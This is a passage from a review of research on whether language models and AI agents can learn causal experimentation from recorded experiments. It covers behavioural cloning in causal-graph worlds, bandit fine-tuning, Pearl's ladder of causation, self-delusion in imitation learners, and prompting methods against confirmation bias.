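Small batches are another source of error. Suppose an agent spends its whole budget testing ten designs on 20 drones each, and every design has a true survival rate of 70%. The best batch will show about 85% survival on average, but that design will still save only 70% in the final and lose. The agent has introduced selection bias by choosing the design for its unusually good result. Telling a 75% design from an 82% one reliably would take more than 500 drones for each. Among designs that scored between 75% and 85% in the tests,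 those from sessions without full causal credit lost 4.5 points in the final, while those from sessions with it gained 3.0. Chen and colleagues see this as evidence that causal understanding protects against overfitting. But the antenna's effect is much larger than the noise. A difference as large as 40% versus 85% will usually show up in two batches of 20, so bad luck can't explain most of the agents' failures to find it.

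Changing the archive gives a more direct estimate of the harm from selection bias. The table shows average survival for the step-by-step agents in the basic scenarios.

| Archive | Antenna | Altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors only | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| None | 71.3% | 64.3% |
| Balanced sample | 74.3% | 70.8% |

A balanced archive raised survival by 8.7 points on average (7.2 with a single prompt) and closed about half the gap to the published optimum. The other half could come from noise, poor searching or a failure to find the mechanism. The step-by-step agents did slightly better with no archive than with the biased one, which suggests they trusted it too much.

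We can't tell which from survival rates, because a design can do well without causal insight. The rule that puts maximum armour on every part won every time in four of the six altitude scenarios with unchanged conditions, with about 78% survival. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 69.9% across those six.

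## Can a system learn how to experiment from recorded experiments alone?

Language models learn mostly from text that other people wrote, including many accounts of experiments that the models had no part in choosing. This might be why agents so often choose poor experiments, if experimenting can't be learned by reading. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen, Stephanie Chan and colleagues argued that a system can, in principle, learn from records of past experiments how to run new ones successfully, and they trained several systems that did.

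Most of their systems learned by behavioural cloning. In this method, a system receives a record of what an expert saw and did, and learns to predict the expert's next action. It never acts during training, so it gets no data on what would have happened if the expert had acted differently.

### Explore first, then use the results

The argument has four steps:

1. Collect records from many worlds with different causal graphs. In each world, the expert sets every variable in turn, watches what happens, and then uses the results to reach a goal.
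2. The experimenting part is the same in every world: do(X₁ = x₁), do(X₂ = x₂) and so on. A good copier can repeat it in a new world without knowing anything about that world.
3. By repeating it, the copier obtains the same information about the new world that the expert would have obtained.
4. The copier must then turn this information into an action that reaches the goal. The records contain many examples of experts doing so, and no information is missing, so nothing in principle prevents the copier from generalising.

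The system learns how to experiment from its training, then learns the facts about a new world by experimenting there. Similarly, a cook who has learned to taste soup before salting it doesn't need to know beforehand how salty it is.

The argument assumes a finite set of variables without feedback loops. The copier must be able to see and set all of them after training, and the records must show an expert's interventions and their results. The argument also assumes that setting one variable at a time reveals every effect, which isn't true of an empty blicket machine with an AND rule. Lampinen and colleagues note that an expert in such a world would have to intervene on combinations of variables, and that testing each variable separately isn't the most efficient plan anyway.

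Passive data can come from interventions, as when someone reads the results of another person's experiment in a scientific paper. Lampinen and colleagues use this point to answer Judea Pearl's argument that a system fitted to data can't get beyond association. They accept that confounding can mislead a system trained on an expert's records, as Pedro Ortega and colleagues had shown. Lampinen and colleagues' argument also doesn't guarantee that a real neural network will generalise at steps 2 and 4, so they ran experiments to test whether it would.

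### A link that never appeared in training

The first worlds had five variables, A to E, with a new graph, new weights and new noise in every episode. The agent, a small transformer network, had five steps to experiment and then had to make one named variable as large as possible. It could act only by setting a variable to 4 or −4. The expert began with a random variable and worked through the rest in order, choosing the sign at random each time, and then took the best action for the goal.

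In the training records, D never affected E, even indirectly, although a common cause could make the two vary together. In the test worlds, the goal was to maximise E, and the strongest influence on E ran through D. In one version of the test, setting D was the best action. In the other, D was an intermediate step, and the best action could be to set one of D's causes. The network had a separate input and action for each variable, so its design included no assumption that what holds for B and C could also hold for D and E.

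The agent came close to the highest possible reward in both versions. But simple rules can also earn a good deal in these worlds, so the researchers checked how often its choices matched the expert's and how often they matched each of four rules:

- repeat the intervention that gave the goal variable its highest value
- repeat the intervention that changed the goal variable most, reversing the sign if the change was downwards
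- choose the variable with the steepest correlation with the goal
- do the same while controlling for the other variables

The agent matched the expert significantly more often than it matched any of these.

An invented example shows why the first two rules can fail. Suppose C := f(0.5A + 1.5B), where f leaves positive numbers unchanged and divides negative ones by five, as in the researchers' worlds. All variables start at 0 and there is no noise.

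| Action | Value of C | Tried while exploring? |
|---|---|---|
| A = 4 | 2 | yes |
| B = −4 | −1.2 | yes |
| B = 4 | 6 | no |

Both rules choose A = 4, because it gave the highest value and the largest change. The best action is B = 4, which the agent has not tried. To find it, the agent has to account for how the world shrinks negative values. When Lampinen and colleagues removed this shrinking, the simple rules performed closer to the expert, and the agent's advantage over the rules was smaller.

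None of this shows that the agent recovered the causal graph. To maximise E with one action, it needs each variable's total effect on E, but not which effects are direct. The researchers scored its rewards and choices and didn't ask it for a graph, so they mainly tested how well it made decisions.

They also tested whether the agent's own interventions mattered. They trained and tested one agent without an exploration phase, and let another watch the variables but not change them. The agent that watched did better than the one with no exploration phase, but both did much worse than the agent that could intervene, even in worlds drawn from the training distribution. The agents had not learned enough from the records to do without experiments in a new world.

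The variety of the records mattered too. The main training set covered 1,277 different graph structures, with a practically unlimited supply of episodes. With 428 structures, the agent still generalised to the new link to some extent. With 195, it generalised poorly and got worse as training went on, which suggests it was memorising. It coped better with a change in the equations. An agent trained only on linear worlds still earned more than 75% of the possible reward in worlds whose equations shrank negative values.

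### Testing only the variables that matter

A second version of the task had ten variables, but only five mattered in any episode, and a cue showed the agent which five. The expert intervened only on those. Lampinen and colleagues kept some sets of five out of the training records, then tested the agent on those sets, with causal links it also hadn't seen.

The agent quickly learned to test each relevant variable exactly once and leave the others alone, even for sets of variables it had never seen. It then used the results well. It could assemble a new sequence of experiments from the cue, so it had learned something more flexible than a list of actions and didn't need to have seen all 252 ways of choosing five variables out of ten.

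However, the cue removed the harder part of planning, which is choosing what to test. A biologist needs some basis for suspecting five genes out of thousands, but this agent was given its candidates. The sequence of interventions also didn't depend on results, since the expert carried on down the list whatever the first intervention revealed.

### Learning from explanations

In the next worlds, which were closer to a video game, the agent saw a room of objects as pixels. The objects differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, the agent earned a reward for picking up the object that was unique in one of these features, without being told which. In three practice trials, it had a magic wand that could change an object's features. For example, it could make one object a different colour from the rest, then pick it up to find out whether colour was the feature that mattered. In the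 final trial, it had no wand and faced several objects that were each unique in a different feature.

After training on an expert's records, the agent handled new combinations of features as well as familiar ones. For some features, the room could be set up so that changing one object made a different object unique, and the agent had to pick up that other object. The training records had this complication for at most two of the three features, but the agent also generalised to the harder case where all three had it.

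The agent needed help to learn this, so during training the program added short explanations to the expert's actions, for instance that shape was the feature that mattered or that a particular object was the only square one. The agent had to predict these explanations as well as the actions. Agents that predicted only the actions learned much less effectively and generalised less well, although the expert behaved the same way in both cases.

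Explanations can even make up for ambiguous records. In a separate experiment without a wand, the rewarded object in every training episode was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so no amount of this data could show which feature earned the reward. In the final test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape tended to pick the object with the unique shape, and those trained on texture explanations tended to pick the one with the unique texture.

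The explanations identified which feature to attend to, and these agents applied that information rather than working out the cause from confounded data. This is still relevant to language models, since people who write about experiments often say why they ran them and what the results meant.

### A language model with four examples

Lampinen and colleagues then turned the same game into text for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. They gave it four example episodes in the prompt and let it play a fifth.

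In one example, the expert faces three striped white squares, turns one pink and gets no reward for choosing it. According to the written explanation, this means colour can't be the feature that matters. With three striped black ellipses, the expert turns one into a trapezoid and earns the reward. It then tests texture and gets no reward. The last choice is between a solid purple ellipse, a solid green trapezoid and a striped green ellipse. The expert chooses the trapezoid because it is the only object of its shape.

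Only two features were ever the answer in the four examples, and in the fifth episode the answer was the third. The model had to run the experiments, identify the new answer from the results, and choose accordingly. It succeeded when the examples included explanations and reasoning and the model could write its own. Without explanations and reasoning, it had some success with the features that had been answers in the examples but failed to generalise to the new one. In further tests, either explanations or reasoning alone helped substantially, but the results were most reliable with both. The model still did far better than chance when the researchers added a fourth object to the last choice.

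Results from examples in a prompt warrant some caution, because *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) reports that language models given records of actions and rewards mostly imitate the actions. Reversing the rewards or making them random had very little effect, and even shuffled or corrupted records worked about as well as real ones. But Chinchilla must also have used the results of its own tests, because copying the answers in the examples would have led it to the wrong feature.

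The experiments themselves were closer to copying. The expert in the examples always tested colour, then shape, then texture, which took three tests every time. With three equally likely features, two tests are always enough, and a player who stops as soon as the answer is clear needs 1.67 on average.

The researchers also tried examples from an expert who stopped testing new features once one had earned a reward. The model did noticeably worse with these, and its performance collapsed when texture was the held-out feature. This expert tested texture last, so when the answer was always colour or shape, the examples never included a texture test. The fixed routine tested texture in every example, even though texture never earned a reward. Chinchilla could therefore carry out a test it had seen fail and recognise that it had now succeeded. It was much worse at adding a test that the examples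 didn't contain, although it could presumably have worked out from the rest of the text that textures can differ too. The evidence comes from one 2022 model and a handful of prompts, but it illustrates the difference between following a routine and designing an experiment.

### Experts whose next test depends on the last result

Later work has mostly extended these findings rather than repeated them. Several groups trained language models on experts that choose each action based on earlier results, which the expert in the graph worlds did not do.

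Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), in *EVOLvE*, used bandit problems. A bandit is a set of options with unknown average rewards, like a row of slot machines, and the player has a limited number of turns in which to earn as much as possible. Their expert was an algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound), which at turn t picks the option with the highest value of

average reward so far + C × √(log t ÷ times tried)

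where C sets how much the algorithm values exploration. Suppose one option has averaged 0.6 over 50 tries and another has averaged 0.5 over 5. With C = 0.5, their scores at turn 55 are 0.74 and 0.95, so UCB tries the less familiar one.

The researchers either put five of UCB's games in the prompt or fine-tuned the model to predict UCB's choices. They scored each model and method by its win rate, the share of its comparisons with the others that it won by a statistically significant margin. UCB won 90.6% of its comparisons in simple bandits and 96.4% in a film-recommendation task, where the best choice depends on the user.

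| Model | Simple bandits | Films | Films, with UCB's calculations supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.7% | 0% | 46.4% |
| Flash with five UCB games in the prompt | 27.5% | 3.6% | 60.7% |
| Flash fine-tuned on UCB games | 65.6% | 28.6% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.5% | 7.1% | 64.3% |
| Pro with five UCB games in the prompt | 39.1% | 7.1% | 25.0% |

Fine-tuning worked far better than examples, which hurt the larger model. The highest figure, 89.3%, is the least relevant here because the prompt gave the model UCB's estimate and exploration bonus for every option, so it only had to add two numbers and pick the highest total. The rise from 27.7% to 65.6% is better evidence that a model can learn to explore from records, because in that case the model saw only its own past choices and rewards. Fine-tuning on easy games with five options also raised Flash's win rate in hard games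 with twenty options from 34.0% to 48.4%.

A model trained to copy a method can apply it well in some new situations and fail in others. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models on UCB's decisions, with the arithmetic written out. After training on games of 50 turns, the 7-billion-parameter model chose the best option 81.3% of the time in games of 300 turns, compared with 80.6% for UCB and 63.1% for the model without this training. But when rewards were negative, a model trained only on rewards of 0 and 1 systematically miscalculated UCB's formula, and then often made choices that didn't follow from its own calculations.

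*When Greedy Wins* also warns that trained models give up on good options too early. The copying model never chose the best option again after turn 50 in 6.2% of games, compared with 3.1% for UCB and none for the untrained model. With 64 games, that is four games for the copying model and two for UCB, which is weak evidence that copying made the model more short-sighted than its teacher.

A player can collect high rewards in a bandit task without knowing why an option gives them. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) instead used a teacher program that, like the InfoGain Oracle, always asks the question with the highest expected information gain. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on the teacher's records from three puzzles. In the first, the player works out three hidden logic circuits by testing inputs. In the second, it asks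 a simulated user to compare films and then recommends one, and in the third it guesses a secret word from feedback about letters. One version of the records contained only the teacher's actions, while another also wrote out the teacher's beliefs before each action.

| Puzzle | Untrained | Actions only | Actions and beliefs | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits: all three solved | 0% | 92% | 93% | 100% |
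| Films: best one recommended | 3% | 9% | 35% | 41% |
| Word: average attempts | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

In the circuit puzzle, copying actions was enough, and the student chose the most informative question about as often as its teacher did. The quality of the recorded experiments mattered a great deal, since a student that copied a teacher who asked random questions solved only 50% of the circuit episodes.

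Training on actions alone was not enough for the other two puzzles. In the film puzzle, the action-only student's recommendations hardly improved when the researchers gave it the teacher's questions and answers. When they kept the student's own questions but had a Bayesian program make the recommendation, the combination recovered much of the teacher's success. The student had collected useful evidence but couldn't do the calculation needed to turn it into a recommendation. The circuit puzzle requires little calculation, because each answer directly reveals part of the solution.

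This fits what Lampinen and colleagues found with explanations. An expert's actions show which experiment to run next, but not the reasoning that connects the results to a conclusion. In the graph worlds, the agent learned that reasoning from actions alone, with practically unlimited data. In harder tasks, learners have done much better when the records include the reasoning. Li, Chang and Garcia trained each student only once, so smaller differences between their students may be due to chance, but the gains from written beliefs in the film and word puzzles are too large to be.

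*Behavioral Exploration* (2025) takes a similar approach in robotics. It trains a policy to copy recorded behaviour, given the history so far and a measure of how widely that behaviour explores. The policy trains entirely offline, then uses its history to choose actions likely to reach something new.

### Does the skill carry over to a different kind of task?

In all these studies, the learner was tested on new worlds of a familiar type. Li, Chang and Garcia tested whether students could handle an unfamiliar type. They trained students on two of their puzzles and tested them on the third, in all three combinations, using a common format so that unfamiliar commands wouldn't hinder them. The students could solve the two puzzles they had trained on, but on the third they did no better than the untrained model, and in one combination they did worse. They had learned to ask informative questions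 about particular subjects, such as circuits or films, but not how to do so in general.

Jhaveri and colleagues had more success in transferring a testing habit from their number game to the blicket machine. They prompted Qwen3 models to test triples that were opposite to the previous one in some respect, and recorded the tests along with the reasoning. They then trained the models to produce the same responses without the prompt, using 72,000 recorded turns from both solved and unsolved games. The 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter models improved on new number rules and also at finding blickets, which the training records did not include. However, prompting a model without this training directly in the blicket game still worked better.

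Several factors could explain why this training carried over and the other did not. The Qwen3 models could already solve a fair share of blicket games before training, but the Llama model almost never succeeded at two of its three puzzles. The strategy "try something opposite" also makes sense for both numbers and objects, whereas a table of probabilities for the bits of a circuit is no use for recommending a film. Finally, Jhaveri and colleagues trained on ordinary reasoning in words, which may be easier to reuse. Nobody has varied these factors separately.

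Even within one kind of world, a model may learn to use interventions and then fail to do so when other evidence is present. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained small transformers from scratch on records of artificial worlds. In the test worlds, a hidden confounder made X and Y move in opposite directions, although raising X raised Y. Each model read four records and predicted Y after an intervention on X, but did not choose any experiments.

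| Records in front of the model | Right direction | No clear effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four observations | 7 of 50 | 14 | 29 |
| Two observations, two interventions on X | 18 of 50 | 13 | 19 |
| Four interventions on X | 41 of 50 | 5 | 4 |

The failure with observations alone is unsurprising, since the observations suggest the wrong causal direction. The model also failed when it had both observations and interventions, and doubling the number of interventions did not fix this. But when Xun removed the observations at test time, the same model got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds. It had learned to use interventions, but followed the correlation when observations were present. Lampinen and colleagues didn't test this situation, because their agents relied on results from their own interventions. Working scientists usually have both kinds of evidence, and often far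 more observations than experiments.

A system that learns by practice doesn't need an expert to copy. In *Amortized Active Causal Induction with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Annadani, Tigas and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer by trial and error in a simulator to choose interventions. The reward was higher when the causal graph inferred from its data was closer to the true one. The transformer also chose useful interventions in worlds with more variables than it had trained on, and with types of intervention it had never used. This is closer to designing experiments than anything the systems that copied experts did, but the training required a simulator in which the true graph was known.

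Developers can also combine the two methods. *TRACE* (2026) describes training an agent based on Qwen3.5 to diagnose the causes of problems in simulated data. The agent first learned to imitate 1,200 investigations in which Claude Opus 4.8 had reached the correct diagnosis, then trained by reinforcement learning on 5,000 practice cases. The recorded investigations were a warm-up, meant to teach it the answer format, how to use its tools, and what a sound diagnosis looks like.

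## What limits learning from passive data?

The best-known argument against learning causes from passive data comes from Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causal graphs. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels, which he and others also describe as the rungs of a ladder. The windscreen example gives one question for each:

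| Rung | Question | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The windscreen is wet. How likely is rain? | P(y \| x) |
| Intervention | If I hose the windscreen, how likely are the wipers to come on? | P(y \| do(x)) |
| Counterfactual | I hosed it and the wipers came on. Would they have come on if I hadn't? | P(yₓ \| x′, y′) |

In the last row, x′ and y′ are what actually happened, and yₓ is what would have happened under x instead.

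Information from one rung doesn't generally answer questions on the rung above. The example of the two lights showed this for association and intervention, and the same is true one rung higher. Suppose that in a randomised trial, half the patients given a drug recover, and so do half of those not given it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill without it and prevent everyone else from recovering. The trial results would be the same in both cases, but only in the second did the drug cure the patients who took it and recovered.

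Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that this is the normal situation. For almost all structural causal models, data from a lower rung leave questions on a higher one open, and neither more data nor more computing time helps. Assumptions can. If an experimenter already knows that Z is the only common cause of X and Y, and has recorded Z, then plain observations are enough to calculate the effect of X:

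P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z)

where the sum runs over the values of z.

Pearl concluded that a system fitted to observed data stays on the lowest rung of his ladder of causation, whatever it optimises. People still make this claim about language models. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, for example, describes virtually all language models current in 2026 as "provably restricted to Level 1 inference".

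### When the data are text

The theorem is about data from watching a system run undisturbed, but text also records interventions and their results. A forum post, for example, may report that a new battery fixed the car.

In an interview in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), Pearl said that ChatGPT had made him reconsider his proof, and that the ladder's restrictions no longer hold when the data are text. He still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model of its own. He put reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and learns from rewards, at "level one and three-fourths" on the ladder. He argued that a chess program can learn that one move wins more often than another, but can't infer anything about a third move it hasn't tried, or about what two actions would do together.

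Part of that limit applies to every learner. If A alone and B alone both leave a blicket machine off, nobody can tell from those results whether A and B together would turn it on. But Pearl's "nothing" looks too strong. Lampinen and colleagues trained agents on recorded experiments, and those agents did better than rules that could only repeat or reverse an action already tried.

The reply from text therefore refutes the general impossibility claim, but narrower limits remain. Records of old worlds don't determine the causal graph of a new one, so a learner still has to experiment there or find the results of someone else's experiments. The learner also needs accurate probabilities. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model with correct causal knowledge may still predict interventions incorrectly if its picture of the observational data is wrong. For example,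 someone may know that a wet windscreen makes drivers turn on their wipers, but if they misjudge how often drivers notice the water, they will also misjudge how often hosing the windscreen leads drivers to turn the wipers on.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that records of experiments can also lack information that passive data would provide. Suppose light B is on half the time when someone forces light A on, and A is on half the time when someone forces B on. The lights may be unrelated, or a hidden switch may control both. Someone has to watch the panel without touching it to find out which.

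More interventions in the training data don't automatically help a model either. Xun raised the share of interventions from 0 to 100% across six training runs, in worlds where the observed correlation pointed the wrong way. The score for getting the direction of the effect right was 0.5 with no interventions, fell as low as 0.2 in between, and was 0.4 with only interventions.

### A copier that believes its own choices

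A commenter in *At 87 Pearl is still able to change his mind*, an online discussion of the interview, notes that data can contain whole sequences of information, decision, action and outcome. In practice, records often leave out the information behind the decision. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can mislead a system that copies an expert.

For example, suppose an expert chooses between two slot machines, left and right. One pays out 75% of the time and the other 25%, and either is equally likely to be the good one. The expert has been told which is good and plays it 90% of the time. A system trains on recordings of many such experts, which show the plays and payouts but not what the experts were told.

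If an expert plays left, an onlooker can infer a 90% chance that left is the good machine. Suppose the copier then plays by itself, with no information about the machines, and happens to choose left. If it treats this choice as it would an expert's, it assigns a 90% probability to left being good. Left then fails to pay. That result should divide the odds by three, from 9 to 1 down to 3 to 1, so the copier still assigns left a 75% probability. The correct probability is 25%, because the copier's own choice was not evidence about the machines.

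With θ for which machine is good, a for the play and o for the payout, the two calculations are:

- mistaken: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)
- correct: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

They differ only in the term P(a | θ), the probability that an expert would have made that play. The table shows what happens if the copier keeps playing left and keeps losing.

| Losses on left | Mistaken belief that left is good | Chance of playing left next | Correct belief | Chance of playing left next |
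|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 70% | 25% | 30% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% | 10% | 18% |
| 3 | 96% | 87% | 4% | 13% |

Every loss makes the mistaken copier more confident. A more reliable expert makes this worse, because each choice counts as stronger evidence. With these payouts, a copier can get stuck on the bad machine permanently if the expert picks the good one more than 75% of the time. If the expert is less reliable than that, the payouts eventually outweigh the false evidence.

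Ortega and colleagues simulated a version with five options and showed three runs of 20 plays for each kind of agent. Two of the three mistaken copiers settled on a wrong option. By the end, all three agents that treated their own actions as interventions were playing the best option most of the time.

Their remedy is to let the learner choose the actions during training, while an expert who knows the hidden fact reveals at each step what it would have done. The learner has to predict the expert's choice, but what it sees next depends on its own. Its own actions then provide no evidence about the hidden fact, so it learns not to infer anything from them. This requires an expert who is available throughout training, or else a causal model that includes the hidden fact. Recordings alone are not enough, because when the learner moves right where the recording shows a move left, the recording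 can't show what would have followed. A larger collection doesn't solve this. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called learning from recordings alone an open problem.

The problem disappears when the learner can see everything that the expert's choices depended on. It didn't affect Lampinen and colleagues' agents in the graph worlds because they saw every result that the expert used. Human writing can leave out some of this information. For example, a scientist may pick an experiment because of a pilot study that the published paper never mentions. An agent that has learned from such papers might take its own choice of experiment as evidence that it has found the right cause, which from outside would look much like confirmation bias. This is speculation, since the evaluations of confirmation bias didn't test for it.

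Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) give an example with an ordinary language model in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. The model doesn't know who wrote a paper, so it guesses "Maxwell", then treats its own guess as evidence that Maxwell is the author. They prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions removes this delusion, because the new training data contains choices made without the hidden information.

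They also describe a fault that can arise without any hidden fact about the world. In a game of three rounds, the player chooses a diamond or a heart each time. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever they choose next. A player who starts with a diamond wins if the next two choices are also diamonds, and otherwise loses. Among players who choose at random, half of those who start with a heart win, but only a quarter of those who start with a diamond do. Only a third of the winners therefore started with a diamond, so a model that imitates winners starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would win every game it started that way. Repeatedly retraining the model on its own winning games raises that share to a half, then two-thirds, then four-fifths.

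An experiment helps only if the experimenter uses the result well, so a model that learns from people who waste their results may learn that experiments aren't worth running.

### Recordings of poor experimenters

An earlier attempt to learn about the blicket machine from recordings mostly failed. In *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022) let the system test three objects until it chose to start a quiz on which were blickets. Each right answer earned 1 point and each wrong answer lost 1, with a target score of 3.

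One study compared ordinary behavioural cloning with a decision transformer, a network that reads the history so far and picks actions that fit a chosen reward. Both learned from recordings of either a program that acted at random or agents trained by reinforcement learning.

| Learner | Recordings | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | all eight sets | −0.16 to 0.22 |
| Decision transformer | random actions | 0.16 |
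| Decision transformer | agents trained by reinforcement learning | 0.14 to 0.74 |
| Decision transformer | random actions, 5 forced exploration steps | 2.06 |
| Decision transformer | random actions, 15 forced exploration steps | 2.37 |

The random program had a 50% chance of starting the quiz at every step, so half of its games would have had almost no exploration. Forcing the program to explore before the quiz helped the decision transformer far more than switching to recordings of trained agents did.

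These results are compatible with Lampinen and colleagues' success because the conditions were so different. The behavioural cloning system had no memory. Its input included the machine's current state but not the system's earlier tests, so it couldn't combine their results, and forced exploration didn't help. Lampinen and colleagues' network had the whole episode in memory and was trained to copy a thorough expert across more than a thousand graphs, whereas the machine's three objects allow only a handful of explanations. Nobody has changed these conditions one at a time on the same task, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

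### A theorem about near-identical puzzles

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, make a different argument, about how models learn rather than what their data contain. In their task, a model reads a description of which variables are correlated and which are independent, then judges whether a causal claim follows. In large graphs, the decisive information may be a few words out of hundreds, and they argue that standard training can't give those words enough weight.

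Their theorem applies to a model that scores a possible answer by multiplying a list of features φ by a list of learned weights w and adding up the results. The features have length at most κ and the weights have length at most B. If the features of two answers have a similarity of at least 1 − δ, where 1 means they point in the same direction, then

difference in score ≤ Bκ√(2δ)

When B = κ = 1, answers that are 99% similar can differ in score by at most 0.14, and answers that are 99.99% similar by at most 0.014. The weights would have to grow without limit to keep a fixed gap as δ shrinks.

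The theorem's main assumption is that training leaves the features fixed and adjusts only their weights, which researchers call the lazy regime. Roy and Parbhoo assume this of fine-tuning, training on preferences and learning from examples in a prompt. But neural networks can also learn new features, and Roy and Parbhoo accept in their summary that this could avoid the limit. The theorem also requires the two feature vectors to have equal length, a condition the paper omits. If the vectors point in the same direction but one is longer, δ is zero, yet their scores can still differ.

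The experiments are mixed evidence for the theorem. A fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters reached an F1 of 92 out of 100 on puzzles with up to six variables. A smaller fine-tuned model was tested on a new set with more variables, and its accuracy fell from 70% on puzzles with 7 to 10 variables to 35% on those with 21 to 24. But according to the paper's description, the correct answer to every question in this set is "no". A program that always answered "no" would score 100%, so the decline may reflect a tendency to answer "yes" more often as the number of variables grows.

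The theorem doesn't cover an agent that can intervene at test time. A real experiment adds information, and two graphs with nearly identical descriptions may predict clearly different results. Roy and Parbhoo's method uses this idea without running any experiments. It asks a language model questions such as whether D would change if someone set A, and a separate program uses the answers to update the probability of each candidate graph. With this method, the F1 of one model, GLM-5.1, rose from 34 to 93 on the smaller puzzles.

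That is a large gain in reasoning from text, but the model's answers still draw on the same list of correlations, so they can't show which of two Markov-equivalent graphs is true. The paper's leading example, a chain and a fork, is such a pair, although Roy and Parbhoo state that it isn't. Their guarantee is also too strong. For 100 candidate graphs and answers that are right 99% of the time, the formula gives a 99% probability of finding the true graph after two yes-or-no questions. Two yes-or-no answers have only four possible combinations, so they can't distinguish 100 graphs.

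### Models that have also learned by acting

The scores of recent agents don't show what passive training alone can achieve, because most of these models have had other training too. Developers first train a model to predict text, which is passive, and then usually train it further by reinforcement learning. Either stage may explain why gpt-5 solves nearly every AND game. If another model explores badly, reinforcement learning may have trained it to finish quickly.

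Whether reinforcement learning helps agents benefit from exploration depends on what it rewards. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that agents trained only to complete tasks mostly gained little from a separate exploration phase, or did worse with one. Agents whose training also rewarded exploration improved consistently. In bandit games, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and copying an expert both raised scores, but largely by making models better at exploiting what they already knew.

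Chinchilla is a useful exception because it was trained only to predict text, but it is a single model from 2022. Comparing a newer model with its thinking mode on and off doesn't isolate the effect of passive training, since both results come from the same trained weights.

A better comparison would start with four copies of one pretrained model:

| Copy | Further training |
|---|---|
| Base | none, only example games in its prompt |
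| Reader | copies written records of expert experimenters |
| Actor | runs its own experiments and earns rewards for finding the mechanism |
| Shadow | learns from the Actor's full log of actions, results and rewards, but never acts |

All four would then experiment in new worlds, and evaluators would score their choice of tests and the mechanisms they found. The Base and the Reader would show what passive training can achieve. The Actor and the Shadow would have the same data, so if their learning methods were also as similar as possible, a higher score for the Actor would point to a benefit from acting. If the Shadow did equally well, good records would be enough to learn from without acting.

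A second Reader could learn from experts who knew the answer in advance. If Ortega and colleagues are right, this Reader should become too confident in whatever it tests first. The researchers would also have to keep transcripts of other AI agents out of the original training text. Otherwise, even the Base might have learned from models that had been trained by acting.

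## What makes agents experiment better?

Researchers have tried to improve agents' experiments with methods ranging from adding a few sentences to the prompt to retraining the model. These methods can raise an agent's score without making it a better experimenter, because a prompt or a program may supply a decision that the agent would have got wrong. Researchers can test how much the agent has learned by removing the support and testing the agent again, but so far they have done this mainly in studies that retrain models.

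### Prompts that ask for a different kind of test

Jhaveri and colleagues borrowed two instructions from psychologists who had tried to help people with Wason's 2-4-6 task. Under "Think in opposites", the model must pick one property of the last triple and propose a triple that is opposite in that respect. After 2, 4, 6, a model might notice that the numbers are evenly spaced and try 2, 4, 7. Under "Dual goal", the labels DAX and MED replace yes and no, and the model must guess a rule for each label. These labels helped people in the experiment Klayman and Ha discuss.

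The table averages the results for the six models that ran with thinking and the five that ran without it. The ratio is again incompatible to compatible tests.

| Prompt | Rules found, thinking | Ratio | Rules found, no thinking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42% | 0.30 | 19% | 0.44 |
| Think in opposites | 55% | 0.46 | 25% | 0.50 |
| Dual goal | 57% | 0.65 | 13% | 0.46 |

The paper's main gain, from 42% to 56%, is an average over the two prompts in models with thinking. In models without thinking, the first prompt helped a little and the second did some harm. Models without thinking wrote only about 6 to 24 tokens (words or parts of words) per turn, which leaves little room to work out what the opposite of a triple would be. Models with thinking wrote about 1,200 tokens per turn with the ordinary prompt, 1,400 with "think in opposites" and 1,700 with "dual goal", so the improvement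 takes some extra computing.

It isn't clear that the prompts work by reducing confirmation bias. They improved success by almost the same amount, although "dual goal" more than doubled the average ratio and "think in opposites" raised it by only half. With "think in opposites", QwQ-32B's success rose from 50% to 59% while its ratio rose only from 0.36 to 0.37. Perhaps looking for an opposite helps a model identify more properties of a triple and so guess better rules.

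Both prompts give the model a policy for testing and let it fill in the details. The policy may not suit every task, since a guess that is too broad needs positive tests. On the blicket machine, an adapted version of "think in opposites" raised average success from 52% to 62% across five models with thinking. Most of that gain came from Qwen3-32B, which rose from 57% to 86%. Of the four models without thinking, two improved and two got worse.

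### Listing the explanations before testing them

GX-Chen and colleagues suspected that their agents began with too strong a belief in OR rules, so they changed the beliefs the agents acted on. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask the model for possible explanations of how the machine works, and discard any duplicates.
2. Treat all the explanations on the list as equally likely.
3. Ask the model for the action that would eliminate as many of them as possible.
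4. Carry out the action, drop the explanations that the result contradicts, and go back to step 3.

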